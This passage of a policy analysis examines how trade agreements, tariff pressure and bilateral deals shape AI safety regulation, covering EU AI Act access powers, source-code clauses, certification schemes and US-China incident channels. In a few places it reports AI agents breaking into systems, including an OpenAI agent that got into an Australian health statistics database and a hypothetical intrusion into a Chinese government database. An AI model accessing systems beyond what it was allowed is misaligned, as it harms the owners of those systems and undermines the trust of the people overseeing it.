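The European Commission already has a version of the power that Canada lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer supplied was insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations.

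For evaluations under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission restated this power in detailed rules in 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine under the Act. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so Article 92 is not a pre-release check like the one in the Canadian example.

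The EU's drafters seem to have regarded model weights as distinct from source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules listed source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure as separate things the Commission could inspect. This is some evidence of how regulators use the terms, though one government's draft doesn't bind a trade panel.

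The source-code clause gives the largest American developers little help against Article 92. The EU and the United States have no comprehensive trade agreement with such a clause, so it doesn't protect software owned by a Californian company in the EU. It does cover software owned by a British company, which could include work by London-based Google DeepMind if its British company owned the software in question.

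If the Commission demanded source code from a British developer, the United Kingdom could complain under Article 207. The Commission would first point to the exemption for regulators that protect "public safety with regard to users online". That exemption would fit a chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves. It fits less well when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims may never have used the model. For such risks, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions for public security and human life, and explain why API access was not enough. Article 92 would help the EU, because it requires the Commission to tie each request to a compliance gap or a systemic risk.

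The agreement affected the AI Act before anyone could bring a dispute. Most Favoured Nation quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv on an internal note of April 2021, in which the Commission's trade officials asked colleagues to align the draft Act with Article 207. The draft gave authorities and independent auditors "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems. The trade officials wanted to delete the word "full", limit access to checking whether a system complied with the Act, and require everyone who saw the code to keep it confidential. The draft the Commission published later that month contained all three changes.

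This is the best evidence that source-code clauses influence AI law, but the effect it shows is fairly small. Authorities kept their access, and a duty of confidentiality is reasonable anyway. The episode also happened before the EU added its rules on general-purpose models. A smaller country with less legal expertise might have dropped the access provision to avoid an argument.

Critics think the clauses should change before that happens. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that regulators need source code for essential conformity, assurance and audit checks, and proposes revising British trade agreements to allow this while protecting companies' secrets. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, regards the bans as barriers to oversight despite their exemptions. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's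 power grab* warns that Article 19.16 could impede North American efforts to regulate AI. For frontier models, the critics' case is convincing on routine code audits but much less so on safety testing in general, most of which needs no source code.

### AI in trade agreements, and the stalled WTO text

Few trade agreements mention AI in any substantial way. Kushe and Mugdha searched TINA, a database of trade agreements run by the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, and found 18 that had some provision for AI. They also cite a WTO report, which found that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements worldwide had an explicit AI provision as of October 2025.

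A 2019 agreement between China and Mauritius was one of the first trade agreements to mention AI, though only in passing. Australia and Singapore wrote the first separate article on AI in 2020. Like most later AI articles, it commits governments to do their best to cooperate, exchange information and promote responsible use, so a government breaks it only if it doesn't try at all.

Neither figure is a count of source-code clauses. Such a count would be of limited use for frontier AI, because a clause matters only when one party has a frontier developer and another wants to inspect that developer's models. A clause between Australia and Singapore, for example, does little for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

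Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* uses another dataset, TAPED, to separate binding from non-binding AI provisions and test whether the non-binding ones increase trade in sectors that use a lot of AI. A provision could increase that trade without making any AI model safer.

A worldwide ban on government demands for source code once looked possible. More than 70 WTO members began negotiating rules on electronic commerce in 2019. The United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine supported the ban, while China and several developing countries opposed it. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the proposals on source code and the free flow of data. The Biden administration said that Congress and other governments were still debating how to regulate technology companies, and that the matter shouldn't be settled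 for them in trade rules. Business groups and some members of Congress objected strongly.

The three countries leading the talks, Australia, Japan and Singapore, then concentrated on the remaining issues. Their March 2024 draft, a restricted document (WTO, 2024), reflected where they thought consensus was most likely. The text they presented that July covered subjects such as electronic signatures, paperless customs and online consumer protection, but had no source-code clause. The United States still did not endorse it.

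The supporters then asked to add the text to the WTO's rulebook, which requires the consent of all members. India and a few others refused. Kushe and Mugdha described the effort as stalled in December 2025. Adding the text would have affected frontier AI very little, because the participants had already removed the part that mattered most for inspections.

The American reversal is a rare case of a government giving up a trade rule that favoured its own companies so that it could regulate them later. But it applied only at the WTO. Article 19.16 and a similar clause in a 2019 agreement with Japan stayed in force, so American developers kept their protection in Canada, Mexico and Japan.

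### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trade agreements already enforce some standards that have little to do with tariffs. Under the North American agreement, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from an individual Mexican factory that denies its workers the right to organise. It has started more than thirty such cases since 2021. A similar clause for AI could, in principle, target an individual developer that ignored its safety duties.

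The penalty would need to be different, though. Article 19.3 of the same agreement bans customs duties on digital products sent electronically, so a model has no tariff benefit to lose. A government would have to block sales of the model or retaliate against something else.

Kushe and Mugdha suggest starting more modestly, by requiring trade partners to notify each other of AI safety incidents that may cross borders. Such a commitment could have helped Australia in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics database.

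The most developed plan for using trade comes from Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work in four steps:

1. A new international organisation sets minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI. Military AI stays outside the system.
2. The organisation audits each country's laws and regulators. It does not license companies or models, which remains the job of national authorities.
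3. Countries in the system ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that rely on such AI anywhere in their supply chain.
4. They may also stop exporting important inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.

Civil aviation is one of its models. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States makes its own assessment. If a country fails the American assessment, its airlines can't start new routes to the United States, so even a government that cares little about safety audits has a commercial reason to pass one.

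One of the main objections to an international AI regulator is that governments don't want foreign inspectors inside their leading laboratories. Certification would avoid this because the inspectors would mostly examine each country's own regulator. But they would need some way to tell a competent regulator from one that approves everything, which is difficult when nobody is sure how to test a frontier model.

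*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this proposal alongside others and concludes that the science of model evaluation is still immature. Changing the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every dangerous capability. The paper quotes the British AI safety institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Aviation auditors can check whether a country's inspectors follow well-established maintenance rules, but AI auditors would have to begin with simpler matters, such as whether the regulator has legal powers, qualified staff and access to incident reports.

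The organisation would also have to decide which models its standards cover. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager's group suggested covering models trained with more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Other proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover developers in more countries, including many whose models are far from the frontier, so more governments would have to set up a regulator.

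### What the ozone treaty adds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damaged the ozone layer. Members banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was following the rules. By 2009 every member state of the UN had joined.

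Membership can spread quickly under such a rule, because each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's AI developers earn $10 billion a year abroad and that meeting the standards would cost them $2 billion. If certified countries provide 10% of those earnings, staying out costs $1 billion, so the country does better by not joining. If they provide 30%, staying out costs $3 billion, and joining is the better choice.

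The protocol worked partly for reasons other than the trade ban. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for much of their conversion to other chemicals. Large manufacturers had also begun to develop substitutes they could sell. It is hard to say how many countries would have joined for the trade ban alone.

The threat is weaker for frontier AI. Countries that banned CFC imports could buy substitutes, but countries that refused American AI would give up many of the best models and might also lose access to American chips. The United States and China also have very large home markets, so their developers could survive a boycott that would ruin a smaller country's industry. The system could work well if both powers joined and used it to discipline everyone else, but it offers no good response if one of them refuses.

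Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing the supply-chain ban. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible, partly because the finished goods carried no reliable trace of the CFCs. A car designed with help from an uncertified model would present the same difficulty. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, without anything passing through customs.

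### Which standards would count

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some voluntary standards legal weight. It covers compulsory product requirements and the procedures for checking them. These must not discriminate between countries or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a relevant international standard exists, a government must base its requirements on it unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. Requirements that follow the standard for a legitimate aim are presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade.

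The EU lost a case on this point to Peru in 2002. It had allowed only one European species to be sold as sardines, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one that Peru exported, with a suitable label. The standard was voluntary, but the EU could not simply disregard it.

An international standard for testing AI models could have a similar effect. A country that based its tests on the standard would be in a strong legal position, while one that demanded stricter tests would have to explain why the standard was inadequate. Standards can therefore discourage some governments from requiring stricter tests, while leading others to raise their requirements.

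Only some forums can produce a standard with this effect. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's appeal court rejected a standard from a group that new countries could join only by invitation, holding that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. An ITU standard could pass that test, but the G7's code for developers would fail it. American officials therefore have another reason to care who leads the ITU's work on testing models.

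However, the agreement applies to goods. It would cover a medical device or a robot with a model inside, but an online chatbot is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker, and they would cover much of the frontier developers' business.

### Is certification discrimination?

Trade law generally forbids a government to treat the same product differently depending on which member it comes from. Certification would do this, because two equally safe models might be treated differently if only one came from a country with an approved regulator. The digital chapters contain their own version of the rule. Article 19.4 of the North American agreement, for example, forbids members to treat a digital product created in another member country less favourably than other "like" products.

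A dispute over shrimp helps answer this question. An American law of 1989 banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, unless the United States had certified the exporting country's protection of turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeal court ruled against the way the United States had applied the law. The court objected that American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, and that they had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained.

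The United States kept the ban but began accepting comparably effective foreign programmes, and it offered to negotiate with the other countries. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001. A government can therefore certify countries and restrict trade with those that fail, if it judges their rules by results and treats them fairly. An AI scheme could likewise accept different laws that achieve similar oversight. It should probably also let a careful developer in an uncertified country qualify separately, which would answer the complaint about two equally safe models.

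That reply is incomplete because the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which doesn't require a measure to be "necessary", whereas the exception for human life and health does. Governments could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to show that AI agents cause real harm, but they would still have to show that no measure milder than banning a whole country's AI would be enough. They could invoke national security instead, but that would be less credible against friendly countries with small AI industries.

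Even a lawful scheme could be unfair, because a country with few specialists might fail an audit when it could not afford a regulator, even if its developers posed no unusual danger. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by giving poorer countries extra time and money. An AI certification system would need to do the same, and also give these countries a vote on the standards, if they are to see it as more than a new barrier to their exports.

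## Do tariff threats and market-access deals change AI safety rules?

American tariff threats have not changed any rule on frontier AI so far, as far as the public record shows. Since 2025 the United States has used access to its market to oppose other governments' digital rules. It has threatened the EU with tariffs, mostly over laws on competition, online content and tax. It has also offered lower tariffs to governments that promise not to make certain rules. One such promise, made by Malaysia, could restrict inspections of AI models once it is in force. The United States also suspended a technology deal with the United Kingdom that included joint work on advanced models, over a trade dispute about other issues.

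### The EU–US dispute, August 2025 to November 2026

Most of the dispute is about two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own services, and the Digital Services Act makes platforms deal with illegal content. Both heavily affect American companies, but neither requires safety tests for frontier models.

In August 2025 the two sides published the terms of a trade truce in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The United States would charge a 15% tariff on most EU goods, and both sides would address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The specific digital promises were modest. Neither side would put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the EU would not adopt network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge the online services that send the most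 traffic over their networks.

The statement doesn't mention the AI Act. It names other EU laws the US had objected to, including those on deforestation and corporate due diligence, so the AI Act was probably not a priority. It mentions AI only in a passage on the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to match American security requirements for technology. GMF (2025), a transatlantic think tank, pointed out that the framework is not legally binding.

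The threats resumed within weeks. On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, The Washington Times (2025) reported. American companies used the same law in the 1980s to push for stronger patent and copyright protection abroad.

On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Its list of possible targets included Siemens, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Fortune (2025). The European Commission had fined the social media platform X €120 million earlier that month (The Jakarta Post, 2025). BSS, Bangladesh's news agency, reported that the US office also warned other countries against copying the EU's approach. The threats came closest to frontier AI with the listing of Mistral, which could have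 lost American customers because of European rules on search and social media.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and his administration began to rebuild them under Section 301. It still objected to digital rules. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The European Parliament approved the trade deal that month, but another dispute followed, according to Argus Media's *US levels new tariff threat against EU* (2026).

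The US-EU quarrel over tech rules began in July. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump promised to "immediately initiate" an investigation, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*.

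Trump does not appear to have opened the investigation by late November. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion column of 28 November, still called on the administration to open it formally. A column is weak evidence, but a supporter of the investigation would probably not ask for it if it had already begun. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reported in July that an investigation would take months, and that Trump had carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others.

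The EU instead faced a proposed tariff over manufacturing. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed duties on 14 economies that, in the American view, have too much factory capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* puts the EU's rate at up to 15%, with an alternative of 20% if American officials are dissatisfied with consultations or existing commitments. Those commitments include the EU's 2025 promise on digital barriers, so officials could try to use the higher rate against digital rules, even though the investigation was about factories.

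Even a vague link of this kind gives the United States a lot of leverage. The EU sells it roughly €500 billion of goods a year. If sales held steady and no products were exempt, raising tariffs by another five percentage points would add €25 billion a year in duties, about 28 times the July fine on Google. American importers would pay the duties but pass some of the cost back to European exporters. A European government with a large car industry might well give up a digital rule to avoid that.

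The EU hasn't given up its rules so far, and the Commission kept fining American companies after each threat. The threats may have led the Commission to reduce some fines or not open other cases, but outsiders could not easily detect this.

American officials claim that the European rules are protectionist. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, argues that governments compete with one another through technology rules and sometimes write them to favour local industry. Townhall's column quotes a French minister who welcomed a fine on Google as "a new revenue stream", which weakened the European case. The complaint is less convincing for frontier AI, since the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models bind France's Mistral as well as OpenAI. *AI regulation* predicts that the EU and the United States will neither fully align their AI rules nor impose them on each other, and the record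 up to November 2026 fits that prediction.

### What happened to the AI Act

The EU did weaken part of the AI Act during these months. The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. A hiring tool can be high-risk even if its model is small and old. Another set covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and matters most for frontier safety.

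In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text in May 2026. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
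|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The lawyer De Smedt explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) that the amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A frontier developer therefore faced more European supervision in late 2026 than a year earlier.

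The Commission says it delayed the rules because the technical standards weren't ready, and companies are supposed to use these to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first and denied that the EU was backing down.

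This explanation fits the delay to the high-risk duties but not to the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of those models already had a code of practice explaining how to comply, and enforcement began on time. The explanation fits the new dates less well. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Companies now have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner. Fixed dates make planning easier, so this is only mild evidence of another motive.

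European industry clearly got one of the things it wanted when the amendments took machinery out of the AI Act because other safety rules already cover it. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* attributes this to pressure from businesses, notably in Germany, that complained of overlapping rules. According to the Greens in the European Parliament, Chancellor Friedrich Merz held up the final talks by seeking a wider exemption for German industry, which he didn't get. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

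The evidence for American influence is less direct. The Brussels Times mentions "relentless pressure" from the Trump administration over digital rules, along with heavy lobbying by large technology companies. TRT World refers to American concerns about cross-border innovation and AI training. According to The Jakarta Post, the United States offered to reduce steel tariffs in return for weaker digital rules and told its diplomats to lobby against the rules. None of these reports links a specific amendment to an American demand.

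The timing and content of the amendments also suggest that tariffs were not the main cause. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked steel to digital rules in Brussels on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the delay. If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have relaxed the rules on general-purpose models, which mainly affect American companies. Those rules survived, which pleased the Greens.

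American pressure may still have made European politicians keener to cut regulation in general, but they also had their own reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the talk of simplification to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. She regards the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time. Unfinished standards are probably the main reason for the delay, and German lobbying the main reason for the machinery exemption.

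Nobody has really tested whether a tariff threat could protect a frontier developer from a fine under the AI Act, because the Commission had no power to impose one until August 2026. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test than anything in the dispute so far.

### Promises not to regulate

A government can also give up a rule before making it. The EU promised in a 2025 statement not to adopt network usage fees, for example, though that promise may not hold. The statement isn't legally binding, and while the Commission can decline to propose the fees, it can't stop legislators from adding them. Townhall complains that a European Parliament committee took up amendments in November 2026 that could allow such fees.

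The American agreement with Malaysia is written as binding law and much more detailed. Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its main articles don't mention AI, but several could affect how Malaysia regulates it.

Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. That is broader than the source-code clauses in most trade agreements and would more naturally cover model weights. The exemption for regulators closely follows the one in the North American trade agreement, so it covers source code and algorithms but not other proprietary knowledge. On a literal reading, a Malaysian regulator investigating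 an accident could demand OpenAI's code but couldn't make access to the weights a condition of staying in the market. The negotiators may not have intended that, and Malaysia could point to a later article in which both sides recognise their WTO rights to protect essential security and pursue other public policies.

Test results are less of a problem, because a report on what a model can do is not obviously proprietary knowledge about how to build it. Malaysia could also let developers choose between giving access to the weights and accepting tests through an API, so that weight access would no longer be a condition of doing business.

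Article 2.2 could limit Malaysia's checks on products with AI inside them. It requires Malaysia to admit American goods without additional conformity checks if they meet the applicable American or international standards. If Malaysia wanted to test the model inside an imported household robot, the United States could object that the robot had already met American standards. Like the WTO's agreement on technical barriers, the article covers only goods.

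The agreement also affects Malaysia's choice of forum. Article 3.3 requires it to consult the United States before it enters a digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malaysia doesn't need American approval, and Malay Mail (2025) quoted the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, as calling the requirement "just consultation". But another article allows the United States to terminate the agreement and restore its earlier tariff if Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens those interests and talks don't resolve the matter. A pact on testing frontier models would most likely fall outside both articles if it contained no trade terms, but it might fall under one or both if it were part of a trade agreement with China.

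One article could make Malaysia's rules stricter. If the United States restricts a good or service from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt an equivalent measure or agree on a timetable for one. For example, if the United States banned a Chinese model because its safeguards were too easy to remove, Malaysia would have to restrict the model too. This is a little like the certification plan of Trager and his colleagues, in which countries block AI from places with poor oversight, except that the American government alone would decide what to block.

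Malaysia would have no independent panel to settle disputes. If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The United States would probably raise tariffs, and the agreement expressly leaves it free to add them for other reasons too. Malaysia has the same formal right to respond to a breach but far less power to hurt the other side, so in practice American officials would largely decide what "proprietary knowledge" means.

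It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists no implementation date, but it last updated its entry on the agreement the day after the signing. The Supreme Court's ruling also undermined the agreement, because the tariff that the United States could restore as a penalty came from an order under the emergency powers law.

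The proposals of November 2026 would impose a new tariff of up to 18% on Malaysia, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). The National Law Review gives 25% as the alternative rate. The Trade Representative has asked for comments on how far existing reciprocal agreements address its concerns about overcapacity. Malaysia therefore has a reason to keep its promises whether or not the agreement is in force.

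Indonesia, Cambodia and Thailand face the same pair of rates, but they may not all have made the same promises as Malaysia. The outline that Indonesia and the United States announced in July 2025, for example, dealt with customs duties on digital products and transfers of personal data. Whether an agreement affects AI inspections depends on its wording, and for most of these countries the effect would matter only if they tried to inspect an American developer's models.

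### The suspended deal with the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom lost a cooperation deal with the United States in a trade dispute. The two governments had signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House text of the deal, a memorandum of understanding, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and creates no legal obligations.

Only one of the eight AI items in the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal concerns the safety of frontier models. It supports the partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes, the American CAISI and the British AI Security Institute. The institutes are to work towards best practices for measuring AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The other items include joint research, AI for space missions, and exports of chips and models. The United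 States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, which also provide for cooperation between institutes.

Britain's technology deal with the US was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade deal from May 2025. AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal* reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 16 December that the United Kingdom must make substantial progress in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume. Because Britain had agreed to link the two deals, the US suspension was not a breach.

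Accounts differ on what the US wanted from Britain when it suspended their technology deal. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) cites British rules on food and industrial goods. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) adds digital regulation, and BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* cites Britain's digital services tax. None of the three reports a US complaint about how Britain tests AI models.

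The suspension probably did limited damage to that testing, because the two institutes had signed their own agreement in 2024 and the memorandum does not affect existing agreements. The institutes may have lost political backing and new staff exchanges. Suspension would also be an odd threat to make over a safety rule, because the United States benefits from British research on American models.

The greater danger is that linking safety cooperation to trade makes it less dependable. If a dispute over beef or taxes can interrupt it, British officials can't be sure that American test results will arrive when a dangerous model appears. BISI expects the United Kingdom to look for more technology partners in Europe and Asia. These partners could replace some of the shared research but not the American government's contacts with the main frontier developers.

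The two sides planned to resume talks in January 2026, but neither appears to have announced since then that the deal is operating. The first meeting of its ministerial working group, due within six months of the deal becoming operative, would be a clear sign that it is.

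## What do bilateral AI safety and security deals commit governments to?

Bilateral AI safety and security deals mostly commit governments to talk to each other and share information. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but no public report showed the warning channel working. AI safety institutes have tested real models together, although they can't force developers to cooperate. Deals on chip exports are easier to enforce because the United States can stop the shipments. However, the published conditions of these deals protect American technology and don't require anyone to test a model.

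### The United States and China, from Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. The United States had already made the nuclear commitment on its own in 2022, so the main change was that China joined it. The statement covers only that decision, so a government could honour it and still let AI interpret the radar data used to warn a president of an attack.

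Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the presidents had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

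An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that the two trade negotiating teams had taken over most of the coordination on AI. It suggests a practical reason, which is that the teams already had a fairly stable and frequent channel.

The September summit in Washington produced the first written commitments. The American text is another fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI.

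China's one-page statement confirmed the incident channel and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statement also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

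The presidents described their aims differently. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Xi as wanting AI development to be "always under human control". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. His two descriptions of China's position contradict each other, and neither suggests that he saw the talks as a way to make new rules for developers.

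Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a call for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV reported on the meeting the next day. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, although the White House had promised another exchange by November. The presidents' conversation may have counted as that exchange.

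### The incident channel and the exchange on testing

The channel is supposed to stop an AI accident, or a misunderstanding about one, from becoming a national security crisis. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

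Older agreements were clearer. For example, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified both what each had to report and how quickly. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

Suppose an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese government database, as one did in Australia. The White House would first have to find out, but the incident reports California requires go to a state office. American officials would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing, and whether to name the model or explain how it got in. The explanation would help Chinese engineers repair the database but might also give Chinese hackers a new method. Without written terms, officials would have to make these decisions during the crisis, when they would be least willing to admit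 a mistake.

Even a call with no technical detail could be valuable, because Chinese officials would have less reason to retaliate if they believed that the break-in was an accident. But they would have to answer the call and believe the caller. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

By mid-November the channel still wasn't running. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, didn't say whether it was operational when he spoke about it on 10 November, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. A few days later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the channel was not operational and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the Shenzhen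 meeting, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism. This wording is weaker than the White House's in September, but it is a newspaper's summary and may not reflect a change in either government's position.

Bessent also said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement, made in a prepared speech, doesn't oblige either government to test a model, reveal a result or give the other side's experts access to its developers, and no report shows that the exchange has begun.

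Sharing methods could still make models safer in both countries. A Chinese laboratory would have no obvious reason to ignore a better way to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Tests of hacking skill are harder to share, because a developer can also use the tasks to train a model to hack. An exchange would therefore probably start with tests that reveal little about how to do harm.

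### Human involvement in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. He gave two versions of it in the interview, according to Reuters. One was that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

If a commander orders an attack by a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, the order satisfies the second version because a person launched the operation. It breaks the first version if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Even the first version, which is stricter, requires only that a human be "involved", which might mean studying each target or approving a long list in a few seconds.

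The Chinese wording is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's description but doesn't mention military operations, so the promise about military AI rests on one American official's account. Udinmwen noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

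The table shows how much of the US–China record is in writing.

| Subject | Best public evidence | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Both governments' accounts of the 2024 meeting | Statement of policy, with no checks |
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments' September statements | No separate November session announced |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Not operational in mid-November; no launch reported since |
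| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech of 10 November | No exchange reported |
| Humans in other military decisions | Bessent's interview; a general Chinese statement on human control | No published text or monitoring |

### The trade talks alongside

The same summits dealt with tariffs, farm goods and minerals. In September the presidents extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 and continued work on cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit included no start date for the tariff cuts.

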